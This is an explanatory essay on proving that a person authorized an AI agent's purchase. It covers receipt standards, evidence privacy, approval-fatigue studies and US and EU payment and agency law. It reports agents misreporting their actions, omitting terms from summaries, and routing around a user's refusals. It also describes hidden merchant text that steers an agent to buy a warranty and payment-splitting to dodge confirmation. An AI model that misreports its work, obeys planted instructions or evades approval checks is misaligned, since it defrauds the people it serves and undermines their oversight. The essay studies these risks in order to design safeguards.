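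The latest versions appear to be revision 10 of Nelson's draft, from June 13, 2026, which expires on December 15, and revision 12 of EMILIA, from August 2026, which expires in February 2027. Both authors have narrowed their claims. Nelson first promised to remove the operator as a trusted third party, but in revision 10 promises only to reduce reliance on it. In July, Schrock wrote that a receipt could prove offline that an authorized human approved an action "exactly once". According to revision 12, an offline receipt cannot rule out that a separate system acted on the same approval. The newer claims are more accurate, so anyone evaluating a product based on either draft should ask which revision it follows.

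Software exists for both, but it is immature. Nelson classifies the delegation software as an alpha prototype, and it only simulates the secure hardware check. An outside developer's program for checking EMILIA receipts passed 164 test cases in July. The procedure that the bank would use before paying is newer, though, and all its tests come from EMILIA's own project.

The word "receipt" is becoming ambiguous. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes a growing family of drafts whose receipts attest to different things, such as a delegation, a policy decision or a human approval. Birkholz and colleagues use the word only for proof that a log contains a statement. A vendor who offers "a signed receipt" should therefore explain what the signer attested to.

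### Keeping evidence without exposing people

The most useful evidence can also be the most intrusive. A video of Ana approving the purchase might show her home and her driver's license. Her conversation with the agent could reveal that she needs the van because she lost her job. If someone steals a stored scan of her face, she cannot replace her face as she would a password.

Much of this material doesn't need to be in the authorization record. A note that the face matched is enough for most disputes, and the company that made the check can keep the scan. If the scan is deleted, though, it can't be compared later.

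EMILIA lets an agent explain why it is asking for approval, but Schrock warns that these explanations can leak business details or parts of prompts into long-lived records. Fixed codes such as "amount over limit" are safer. Nelson requires logging the full context of every refused action, which would help an investigator find an attack but could also collect a lot of private information.

A public log can hold a hash while the companies keep the text privately. A plain hash protects short or predictable text poorly, however. If a log contained the hash of "Warranty: $2,000", anyone who guessed the format could try every whole-dollar price up to $18,000 in a fraction of a second. Adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this:

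*d* = H(salt ‖ text)

Anyone entitled to check the text receives the salt with it. A log can still reveal patterns. Nelson's log entries include a hash of the submitter's public key, so if Ana submitted her receipts herself with the same key each time, a reader could see how often she used an agent.

Selective disclosure uses salted hashes to reveal part of a signed record. The bank's app could hash each field of Ana's approval with its own salt and sign the list of hashes. To settle the warranty dispute, the bank would give the dealer only the warranty field and its salt. The dealer could check that the field belongs to the signed record without seeing Ana's address or other purchases. The SD-JWT format already supports this, and an internet draft, *SD Succession Receipts* (2026), applies the same approach to another kind of receipt. A party might disclose only the fields that help its case,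 so a court may need the power to demand the rest.

### How long to keep it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organizations from keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than they need it, but its right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. A sensible policy would set different retention periods for different kinds of evidence. The bank could keep the signed terms of the van purchase until the deadline for suing has passed, and delete any video much sooner unless a dispute begins.

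Salted hashes largely reconcile an append-only log with the need to delete data. Once every holder has deleted the text and the salt, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the text, and the proofs for other entries still work. If the dealer and the bank both delete Ana's terms early, however, the terms cannot be recovered from the log.

Long retention also means that a signature that is secure today may become forgeable while the record is still being kept. In *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*, Schrock (2026) notes that this could happen before a legal retention period of five or six years ends. The usual remedy is for a time-stamping authority to sign the old record again with a stronger method while the original signature is still trustworthy. If the authority waits until forgery is possible, the new signature cannot show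 that the old one was genuine.

### Standards for consent records

Organizations already keep records of consent to the use of personal data, partly because the GDPR requires those that rely on consent to be able to demonstrate it. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, published a specification for consent receipts in 2018. In 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a more detailed one, ISO/IEC TS 27560. It covers the record an organization keeps and the receipt it can give the person. The fields include the privacy notice, the organization's purposes for using the data, and when the person gave or withdrew consent.

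Such a record could show that Ana let the agent company share her address with dealers, but not that she agreed to pay $2,000 for a warranty, because consenting to the use of data is different from approving a purchase. Designers of authorization receipts could still borrow the record's reference to the exact version of the notice the person received and its history of consent, including any withdrawal.

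## Whether the person understood

A signed receipt can show which words Ana approved and when, but not whether she approved them knowingly. Under the uniform act, a notary is expected to judge that in person, while some delegation token designs are meant to show it with a signature alone.

"Knowingly" covers both noticing a term and understanding it, and lawyers often pair it with "voluntarily". Ana notices the warranty if she reads the line about it, and she understands it if she realizes that canceling will not get her $2,000 back. She acts voluntarily if she is free to refuse. A bank or court has to infer all three from what she did.

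| State | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time on the screen; opening the refund terms | She may have put the phone down to answer the door |
| Comprehension | A correct answer to a question about the terms | She may have guessed, or someone may have told her the answer |
| Voluntariness | A private conversation; not canceling once she is alone | She may still be afraid |

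Recording more about a person does not necessarily make it safer to infer that they understood. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks that had one, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they failed and 10.8 minutes on those where they succeeded. Smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch measured their heart and breathing, but neither reliably showed who had dealt with the defect.

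Many websites ask customers to tick a box saying they have read and understood the terms. A tick from Ana would be little evidence that she understood, since the people who missed defects were about as confident as those who fixed them. The time she spent on the terms is better evidence, especially when it is short. If she approved a page of terms after two seconds, she almost certainly hadn't read it.

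### Warnings that people see often

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it in 102 students who installed apps on their own phones for three weeks. Each app displayed the permissions it requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the four.

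At the start, students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76 percent. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so habituation does not require many prompts. They had passed the quiz, so they knew the rule, and it was probably their attention that declined. Proof of what someone understood on the first day is therefore weak evidence about an approval three weeks later.

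People also tend to miss changes in text they expect to be familiar, such as a dealer's refund clause, which usually looks like every other refund clause. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, summarized by Vance and colleagues, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that few people pay attention to or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if they resemble familiar boilerplate.

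Unexpected login prompts are a closer parallel to approving a payment. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, gave 65 people a series of logins to approve on their phones. Each prompt showed a code to compare with the one on the login screen, and a mismatch meant the login might be an attacker's. Participants approved more than 95 percent of their own logins but also about half of the attackers'. They took about eight seconds either way, so they apparently did not slow down when the login was an attacker's. Codes probably help somewhat, since people caught only 31 percent of attacks in an earlier study of simpler prompts. In the 2025 study, 41.5 percent of participants said they always checked the code, which is another reason to discount what people say about how careful they are.

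### How often people approve what agents ask

The largest body of data on approvals for AI agents comes from Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent.

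A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Measuring care requires including a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

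The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative, auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, fatigue cannot fully explain the approvals if five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that a paid study was safe.

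These automated checks may protect users better than prompts do, but they can't consent on a user's behalf. If software had reviewed and approved Ana's purchase, the record would show only that a program detected no problem with the $2,000 warranty.

An experiment with ordinary consumers comes closer to her case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested.

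| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Insurance approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 35% |
| A model passed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 10.0 | 46% | 50% |
| The user set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 61% |

The prompts in the last row appeared only to people who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, so the higher rates there do not prove that writing rules makes people careless. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. People reported feeling in control under all three designs, although the designs differed in how much they let through.

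Approving the insurance may not have been a mistake either. The screen described it in plain language, and someone who had not thought about insurance may have decided that $12 was a good price. Before the task began, participants had said which actions an agent should never take. When 56 of these came up for approval, they approved 24, which is more troubling. They may have changed their minds, or they may not have connected the prompt with their earlier answer, and the approval record looks the same in both cases.

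Repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the refusals.

### When the agent writes the summary

Suppose Ana's agent had sent her this message before paying: "I found a used van at one of your dealers. The total is $17,400, which is within your budget. Shall I buy it?" Each statement is true, but the message omits the warranty. If Ana taps "yes", her signature on the message proves that she accepted a total of $17,400, but it is poor evidence that she accepted a warranty, because the agent asking for her authority chose what she would see.

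This can happen even if the agent has no motive to deceive her, because it may simply have missed the warranty. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) raised the total price in a simulated shop by 20 percent, and an agent using GPT-5.1, an older model, never detected the change. The warranty raised the price of Ana's van by only 13 percent. Newer models may do better, but a person who reads only the summary can't tell whether the agent missed a price increase.

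An agent's account of its own actions is sometimes wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also found agents misrepresenting what they had done, based on users' reports of failures. Users then have to rely on a report that may be inaccurate or check the record of the agent's steps themselves.

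More explanation from the agent may not help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people in that study found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's "reasonable" process. A summary of how the agent had compared nine vans might therefore make Ana more willing to approve, even though she would learn nothing from it about the warranty.

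Watching an agent work can still protect people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of website designs that manipulate users, participants were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they became less aware of the designs, because the display divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page. One participant wanted the agent to highlight the important terms instead of explaining its reasoning at length.

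An agent's summary is also hard for others to check later. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' websites support purchases by agents, the only record of the terms displayed when the agent decides is the agent's own. If that record omits the warranty, the dealer needs something independent, such as the signed checkout in AP2, to show that the website disclosed it. Approval dialogs can also be manipulated so that what happens differs from what an honest person approved.

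### Testing the remedies

The most promising alternative is a summary that ordinary software builds from the transaction data. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of this with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which would do something the user had forbidden. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send the file to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name looked harmless, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

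Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

| What reviewers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 57% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 77% | 39 seconds |
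| The same facts, organized around the result of the action | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 82% | 33 seconds |

The short description, the most common kind of prompt, did worst. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organizing them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last group's approval rate for forbidden requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than that of the group with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

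The last design took its facts from a separate monitor that recorded the agent's actions without relying on the agent's account of them. It also quoted the user's original instruction word for word. Ana's screen would read "You asked for: a used van for at most $18,000" and, below it, "This order: van, $15,400; warranty, non-refundable, $2,000." No language model would have to decide whether to mention the warranty. But such a summary depends on complete data. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89 percent of violations, and reviewers would not have seen the rest on their screens.

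The evidence for asking fewer, more important questions is mixed. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of proposed plans but 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they seem to engage with larger decisions. They probably reject some plans because they prefer a different one, though, not because they noticed a danger. Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings partly recovered after a day without them, which also favors rare prompts. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than people who saw 18. Fewer prompts may preserve attention, but each one still has to explain what is at stake.

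Requiring Ana to type the price of the warranty before the app accepted her fingerprint would make an absent-minded tap less likely. None of these experiments tested typed amounts, but a 2007 study listed by Vance and colleagues found that people ignored security warnings less often in risky situations when the option buttons kept changing position. Jubur and colleagues describe a similar idea for logins, in which the user has to select the matching code from several and can't just tap "approve" without looking. Typing "2000" would be good evidence that Ana saw the number, but she could still copy it without learning that the warranty was non-refundable.

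A question about the terms tests comprehension more directly. The bank could ask, "If you cancel the warranty next week, how much will you get back?" and give $2,000, $1,000, $500 and nothing as the possible answers. A person who guesses has a 25 percent chance of answering one such question correctly and about a 6 percent chance of answering two correctly. The app should record wrong answers as well as right ones, because someone who can keep trying will eventually choose "nothing" without understanding why it is correct. The app must also ask at the time of purchase, since the students in the habituation study had passed their quiz weeks before they let risky apps through.

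The evidence for a compulsory delay is weaker. In the programming study, people who dealt with the defects took nearly twice as long, but probably because they were checking. A ten-second timer could not make Ana read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best design was also faster to use than the full log, which suggests that how long people spend matters less than what they can do in that time.

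A longer delay could still be useful if it gave Ana a chance to cancel. Yan suggests, but did not test, a short countdown before reversible actions, which then proceed unless the user stops them. Ana's failure to cancel would be poor evidence of consent, because she might never have seen the notice.

Finally, a live person could ask Ana to explain the purchase in her own words. A good interviewer can follow up on a vague answer, which a quiz can't do. A recording of Ana saying "I know I can't get the $2,000 back" would be much stronger evidence than a tap. But an interviewer who reads the same script forty times a day can become habituated too, and one who works for the dealer has a reason to accept a vague answer. Civil-law notaries routinely perform such checks, so it can be done, but their practice doesn't measure how often the checks prevent misunderstandings.

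### Whether friction backfires

A serious objection to all these remedies is that people will learn to click through or turn off safeguards that annoy them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", which some users avoid by disabling every prompt. By June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

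Two smaller studies had similar results. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before a test of permission software. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports show what can happen when users would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session, but not how common automatic approval is among all users, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

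Some people still pay attention after they turn off prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This can be sensible in programming, where the user can often undo a bad change. It would not have helped Ana, because her payment was a single step and she could not take it back.

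The objection is therefore strongest against friction that people encounter all day. A programmer may face hundreds of permission requests in a week, while Ana might buy a van once in several years. She can answer two questions about a $2,000 warranty without getting into the habit of clicking through them. Asking such questions about her groceries would be unnecessary and would teach her to ignore the ones about the van. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests reserving stronger warnings or additional confirmation for actions that are irreversible or hard to recover from. Anthropic makes automated review the default but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.

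For this to work, software must sort purchases by amount, reversibility and payee without relying on the agent's description. It must also count related purchases together, or an agent could avoid the questions by splitting one large payment into several small ones. "Always Allow" should not cover the rare acts, because if Ana could turn off the questions during a grocery order, she would not be asked them about the van. Whether the added certainty is worth the time and money depends on the purchase.

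### Pressure, scams and reduced capacity

Better evidence of attention and comprehension can make coercion harder to prove. Suppose the relative who wants the van threatens Ana, then stands beside her while she reads the terms, types the amount and answers both questions correctly. The record would not show the threat, even with her signature, but it would be excellent evidence that she knew what she was buying, and the dealer could use it against her if she said she had been threatened.

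A notary who sees her alone might notice, but a phone usually can't confirm that she is alone. A bank could call her later, at a number it already has, and ask whether she still wants the purchase. It could also let her cancel without notifying anyone else. Both measures work only if she gets away from the relative while the money can still be recovered. If she lives with the relative, even a three-day cooling-off period may be too short.

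In a scam, the real principal approves willingly. Suppose the van does not exist, and a criminal has copied the photographs from another advertisement. Ana reads an accurate list of what the "dealer" promised, understands it and pays. She would pass any test of whether she understood the terms, because the lie is about the seller. Phoning her to ask whether she knows about the payment would expose an impostor but not this scam, because she would say yes, perhaps with the scammer on another line telling her how to answer.

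The homeowners who signed away their houses while believing they were getting help with their mortgages were in a similar position. A relying party can protect such people only by using information they lack. Ana's bank might know that the dealer's account is a week old or that other customers have reported it. A warning such as "This account opened last week and two people have reported it" would give her a reason to reconsider. A general fraud warning on every payment would probably have as little effect as the students' permission warnings.

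A person with reduced capacity may be unable to understand a decision, however clearly someone explains it. Dementia, a stroke, severe illness or intoxication can all reduce capacity. In many legal systems, capacity depends on the particular decision and when it is made, so Ana might be able to choose groceries but not a loan, or might manage both in the morning and neither at night. Her passkey still works when she lacks capacity, and so does a mandate she signed while well, unless someone cancels it.

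Agents may make mental decline harder to notice. A bank clerk or dealer who meets Ana in person might see that she asks the same question three times or has forgotten buying a van last month. An agent turns a confused request into a clear order, and the dealer sees only the order. The original conversation, if the agent company keeps it, may be the best evidence of her condition, but it is also among the most private.

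Asking every older customer to prove capacity would be insulting and burden many people who have no difficulty. An unusual purchase is a better reason to call, since it can apply to a customer of any age. While she is well, Ana could also name someone the bank may contact if her spending changes sharply. That person should not be able to buy anything for her, because a relative with access to her money may be the one putting pressure on her.

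## What the law accepts as authorization

Courts don't usually require proof that a buyer understood a contract. If Ana signs one without reading it, the terms generally bind her unless someone tricked or threatened her or a consumer-protection law releases her. A judge looks at what the dealer could reasonably conclude from her words and conduct, because nobody could rely on a signature if signers could escape a contract by saying they hadn't read it. In Ana's dispute, though, software took many of the actions, so a judge would first have to decide which of them count as hers.

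### When a human agent binds someone else

Suppose Ana had sent her friend Ben to buy the van, and he had bought the warranty too. American judges would probably start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Ben's purchase could bind Ana through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

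Ben has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Ana said and did, that she wants him to take the step he is taking. This authority covers acts needed to carry out her instruction, such as signing the sale papers, even if she never mentioned them. A $2,000 warranty is not needed to buy a van, so his authority to buy one would depend on details such as whether Ana had bought warranties for earlier cars or had told Ben she was sick of repair bills.

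Apparent authority exists if the dealer reasonably believes that Ben may act for Ana and that belief comes from something Ana did. If she had phoned the dealer and said "Ben is handling this for me", she might owe the $2,000 even though she had privately told Ben to refuse all extras. Ben's own assurance that he could buy a warranty would not be enough. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Ana dismisses Ben at one o'clock and nobody tells the dealer, a sale at two may still bind her.

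Ratification is approval after the event. Ana ratifies the purchase if she says she accepts it or acts as though she does, for example by using the warranty to get the gearbox repaired. She generally has to know the important facts first, so driving the van home would not ratify a warranty she had not discovered. She also can't ratify only part of a transaction, so if the van and the warranty were a single deal, she would have to accept or reject both. She could keep the van and reject the warranty if they were two contracts. A checkout that lists them on separate lines is some evidence of two contracts, but not proof.

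Ben himself may also be liable under agency law. A person who makes a contract for someone else implicitly promises the other side that he has the power to do so. If Ben had no authority of any kind, the dealer could therefore claim its loss from him. If he had authority but used it carelessly, the contract would bind Ana, and she could claim from him.

### Powers of attorney

Ana could also have put Ben's authority in writing with a power of attorney. More than half of American states have adopted versions of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), another model law from the commission that drafted the notarial act.

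A general grant under this act is broad. A human agent with power over a subject, such as personal property, can make contracts on whatever terms they find agreeable to accomplish the purpose of a transaction. If Ben had held a general grant, he could almost certainly have bought the warranty. But the act requires an express grant for certain powers that could empty an estate or upset an inheritance plan. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who inherits an account or insurance policy, and passing the authority to somebody else. General words such as "everything I could do myself" are not enough to grant these powers.

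The act doesn't require a notary for every power of attorney, but it strongly encourages using one. When the principal acknowledges the signature before a notary, the law presumes the signature is genuine. A relying party that accepts an acknowledged power in good faith may treat it as valid and still in force unless it actually knows otherwise. It can also ask the human agent to certify the facts under penalty of perjury and rely on the answer without investigating. A bank that refuses an acknowledged power without a reason the act allows may have to pay the legal costs of the person who takes it to court.

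The protection covers a power of attorney that was only "purportedly" verified before a notary, so it can help a relying party that accepted a forged stamp. The drafters moved much of the risk to the principal because they decided that people would stop accepting powers of attorney if every bank had to investigate each one, and forgers take advantage of that choice.

No American statute gives a dealer comparable protection for treating an AI agent's signed mandate as valid, though a dealer that checks every signature and limit in AP2 has good evidence of authorization.

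### What carries over to an AI agent

Ana could not solve this by naming her AI agent in a power of attorney, because the act defines the holder as a "person". The term includes companies, so she could in principle name the company that runs the agent. The company would then owe her the legal duties of a human agent, including loyalty and care, and it might well refuse to accept them.

The Restatement takes the same view of who can be an agent. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

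This approach is simple, but it can be harsher on Ana than agency law. The dealer has to show apparent authority or ratification if Ben exceeds his authority, but a tool's action is initially treated as its user's even if the user didn't want it. A court could soften this by asking, as in agency law, what the dealer could reasonably have believed about the tool's limits. It could also apply the law of mistake, which may let a party out of a contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. If the dealer had hidden in its listing an instruction to buy the warranty, Ana would have a strong case on either ground, and probably one for fraud.

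It is harder to say who made a mistake when no human was involved. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal was a breach of contract. Most of the judges assessed whether the winning side had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what its programmer had in mind when writing the software, because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A language model has no programmer who decided in advance how it would respond to an offer of a warranty, so a court would need other evidence, perhaps Ana's instruction and what the dealer's staff knew.

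In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must be able to tie each action by an AI to a human principal, and that this is already difficult when one task involves many copies of several companies' models. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an action would count as its own only if it carried the entity's digital certificate. The dealer and Ana could sue an A-corp instead of Ben, though this would help little if it had no money. The certificate would also be better evidence of which entity acted than of whether Ana wanted a warranty.

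### Contracts made by software

Under two American laws, a contract can exist even if no human reviewed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, 1999) is in force in every state except New York, which has its own law. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) covers interstate commerce. Both prevent a court from rejecting a signature or contract just because it is electronic.

UETA attributes a signature to Ana if it was her act. The dealer can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A passkey approval is useful evidence, but the law does not presume that Ana made it. Even if the cryptography is strong, the signature was not her act if she proves that her brother unlocked the phone without her permission.

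The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the resulting terms, so Ana can't get out of a contract just by saying she was asleep. The drafters regarded such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left courts room to adapt the definition.

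UETA leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so it does not determine whether "a used van" covered a warranty. E-SIGN protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, but it does not specify when an action is attributable.

UETA does let people undo some errors. If Ana had bought the warranty herself by tapping the wrong button on the dealer's automated website, and the site had given her no chance to correct the mistake, she could cancel, provided she acted promptly, returned what she had received and had not used it. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual", so it does not clearly apply when her own software makes the error, although the case for a remedy looks just as strong.

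The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 that covers this gap better. It has no force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it accepts contracts that no person reviewed. As between the parties, it attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure they agreed on, or otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. For unexpected actions, it offers a rule that a country can include in its version. The other side may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

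1. The person who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Ana might meet the first condition, although dealers sell so many add-ons that a judge could disagree. She would usually fail the second, because an honest dealer would have seen an ordinary order for a van and a warranty. If the dealer had planted hidden text to trick her agent, she would probably meet both. The rule gives a dealer some reason to keep records showing that it dealt fairly with the agent, and gives Ana a reason to show the dealer her limits. If she put "No add-ons" in a signed mandate, the dealer would find it very hard to deny that it should have known.

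### Who bears the loss of a disputed payment

A payment can be authorized even if the contract behind it is invalid, and a customer who wins against the bank may still owe the dealer. American law treats bank transfers and credit cards differently.

For transfers from a consumer's bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit the customer's loss from an unauthorized transfer, often to $50 if the customer reports the problem quickly. A transfer is unauthorized if somebody else started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorized. But if the customer gave someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorized until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. If Ana gives Ben her card and PIN to buy a van and he also buys a motorcycle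 before she notifies the bank, she bears the whole loss.

It is unclear how this exception applies to an AI agent, but Ana has a problem either way. If the agent is her tool, she started the transfer herself, so nobody else acted without authority. If the company that runs the agent counts as a person to whom she gave access, she is in the same position as she was with Ben. Her best argument would be that an access token is not the kind of access the exception covers, because the bank issued it to the software and she can't use it herself.

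Credit card law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. Here the test is whether the card's user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so the dealer's reasonable belief matters too. Ana also has remedies that don't depend on authority. She can dispute a charge for something she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In some cases, mainly for purchases near home, she can refuse to pay the card issuer for the same reasons she could refuse to pay the dealer, up to the amount she still owes. The card networks' rules provide further ways to reverse a charge, called chargebacks.

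| What happened | Payment from a bank account | Payment by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's brother used her phone without permission | Probably unauthorized, unless she had given him her PIN | Probably unauthorized, unless her earlier conduct suggested that he could use the card |
| The agent bought the warranty within the $18,000 limit | Probably authorized | Probably authorized, but she may be able to dispute the warranty itself |
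| The agent obeyed the dealer's hidden text | Unclear | Unclear, but she can raise the dealer's deception with the card issuer |
| Ana canceled with the agent company but not the bank, and the agent paid | Probably still her loss | Depends partly on what the dealer could reasonably believe |

These are predictions based on the wording of the rules, because courts have not yet decided most of these questions. The last row implies that someone who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank as well as the agent company, and keep proof that they did.

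### European payment rules

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A bank's record that somebody used Ana's card or app does not necessarily prove that she authorized a payment. If she did not authorize it, the bank generally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. She may still have to bear up to €50 of some losses, and all of a loss she caused by fraud or gross negligence. British law is similar.

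European law also regulates how a payer approves a payment. Strong customer authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, drawn from what the customer knows, has and is. For an online payment, the approval must be linked to a specific amount and payee that the customer has seen, and changing either makes the approval invalid. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the requirement covers electronic payments that a user initiates. Another firm, Ashurst, concludes that it applies when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone.

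An open mandate for "a used van, at most €18,000, from one of three dealers" does not fit this rule, because it names neither the exact amount nor the payee. The rule has exceptions for small payments, some low-risk payments, and payees the customer has put on a trusted list at the bank. Unless Ana had listed the dealer, a European bank would normally have to wake her up or wait until morning before paying €17,400, which would restore the pause that her agent removed.

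Merchant-initiated payments may offer a way around this. The customer approves an arrangement in advance and the business later collects the money, as with a gym's monthly charge. The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation that defines these payments for the first time. A committee of the European Parliament approved the political agreement on it by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29, but the regulation was not yet law in early November.

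Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, applies the Council's text to agents. If a customer tells an agent "buy me this", the customer has triggered the payment, not the merchant. The definition also requires the payer to give a mandate to the payee, but a shopper usually gives it to the agent. The exemption from strong authentication applies only where the payer has no involvement in the payment. Labelling the purchase as merchant-initiated in the card message does not change this, because the label is only the sender's claim.

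According to Berryman, the one remaining route is a standing mandate to the merchant itself, with strong authentication when the customer sets it up remotely and the payment provider is involved. This could work for a weekly order from the same grocer. It would not suit Ana, who did not know which dealer would have the right van.

### Qualified signatures and "sole control"

The EU's eIDAS regulation ranks electronic signatures by how strong their evidence is. A court can't reject a signature just because it is electronic, but only a *qualified* electronic signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. German company founders use qualified signatures when they appear before a notary by video.

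A qualified signature must first be *advanced*. It must be uniquely linked to the signer, be able to identify them, and reveal any later change to the document. There must also be a high level of confidence that the signer can use the signing key under their "sole control". A qualified signature also requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity.

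Ana can have sole control of a key that a provider stores on a server, as long as only she can activate it, for example with her phone and fingerprint. But if her agent can activate the key at any time, her sole control is doubtful, and so is the special legal status of anything signed with it. The signer must also be a natural person. A company can use the corresponding "electronic seal", which confirms a document's origin and integrity but is not a person's signature.

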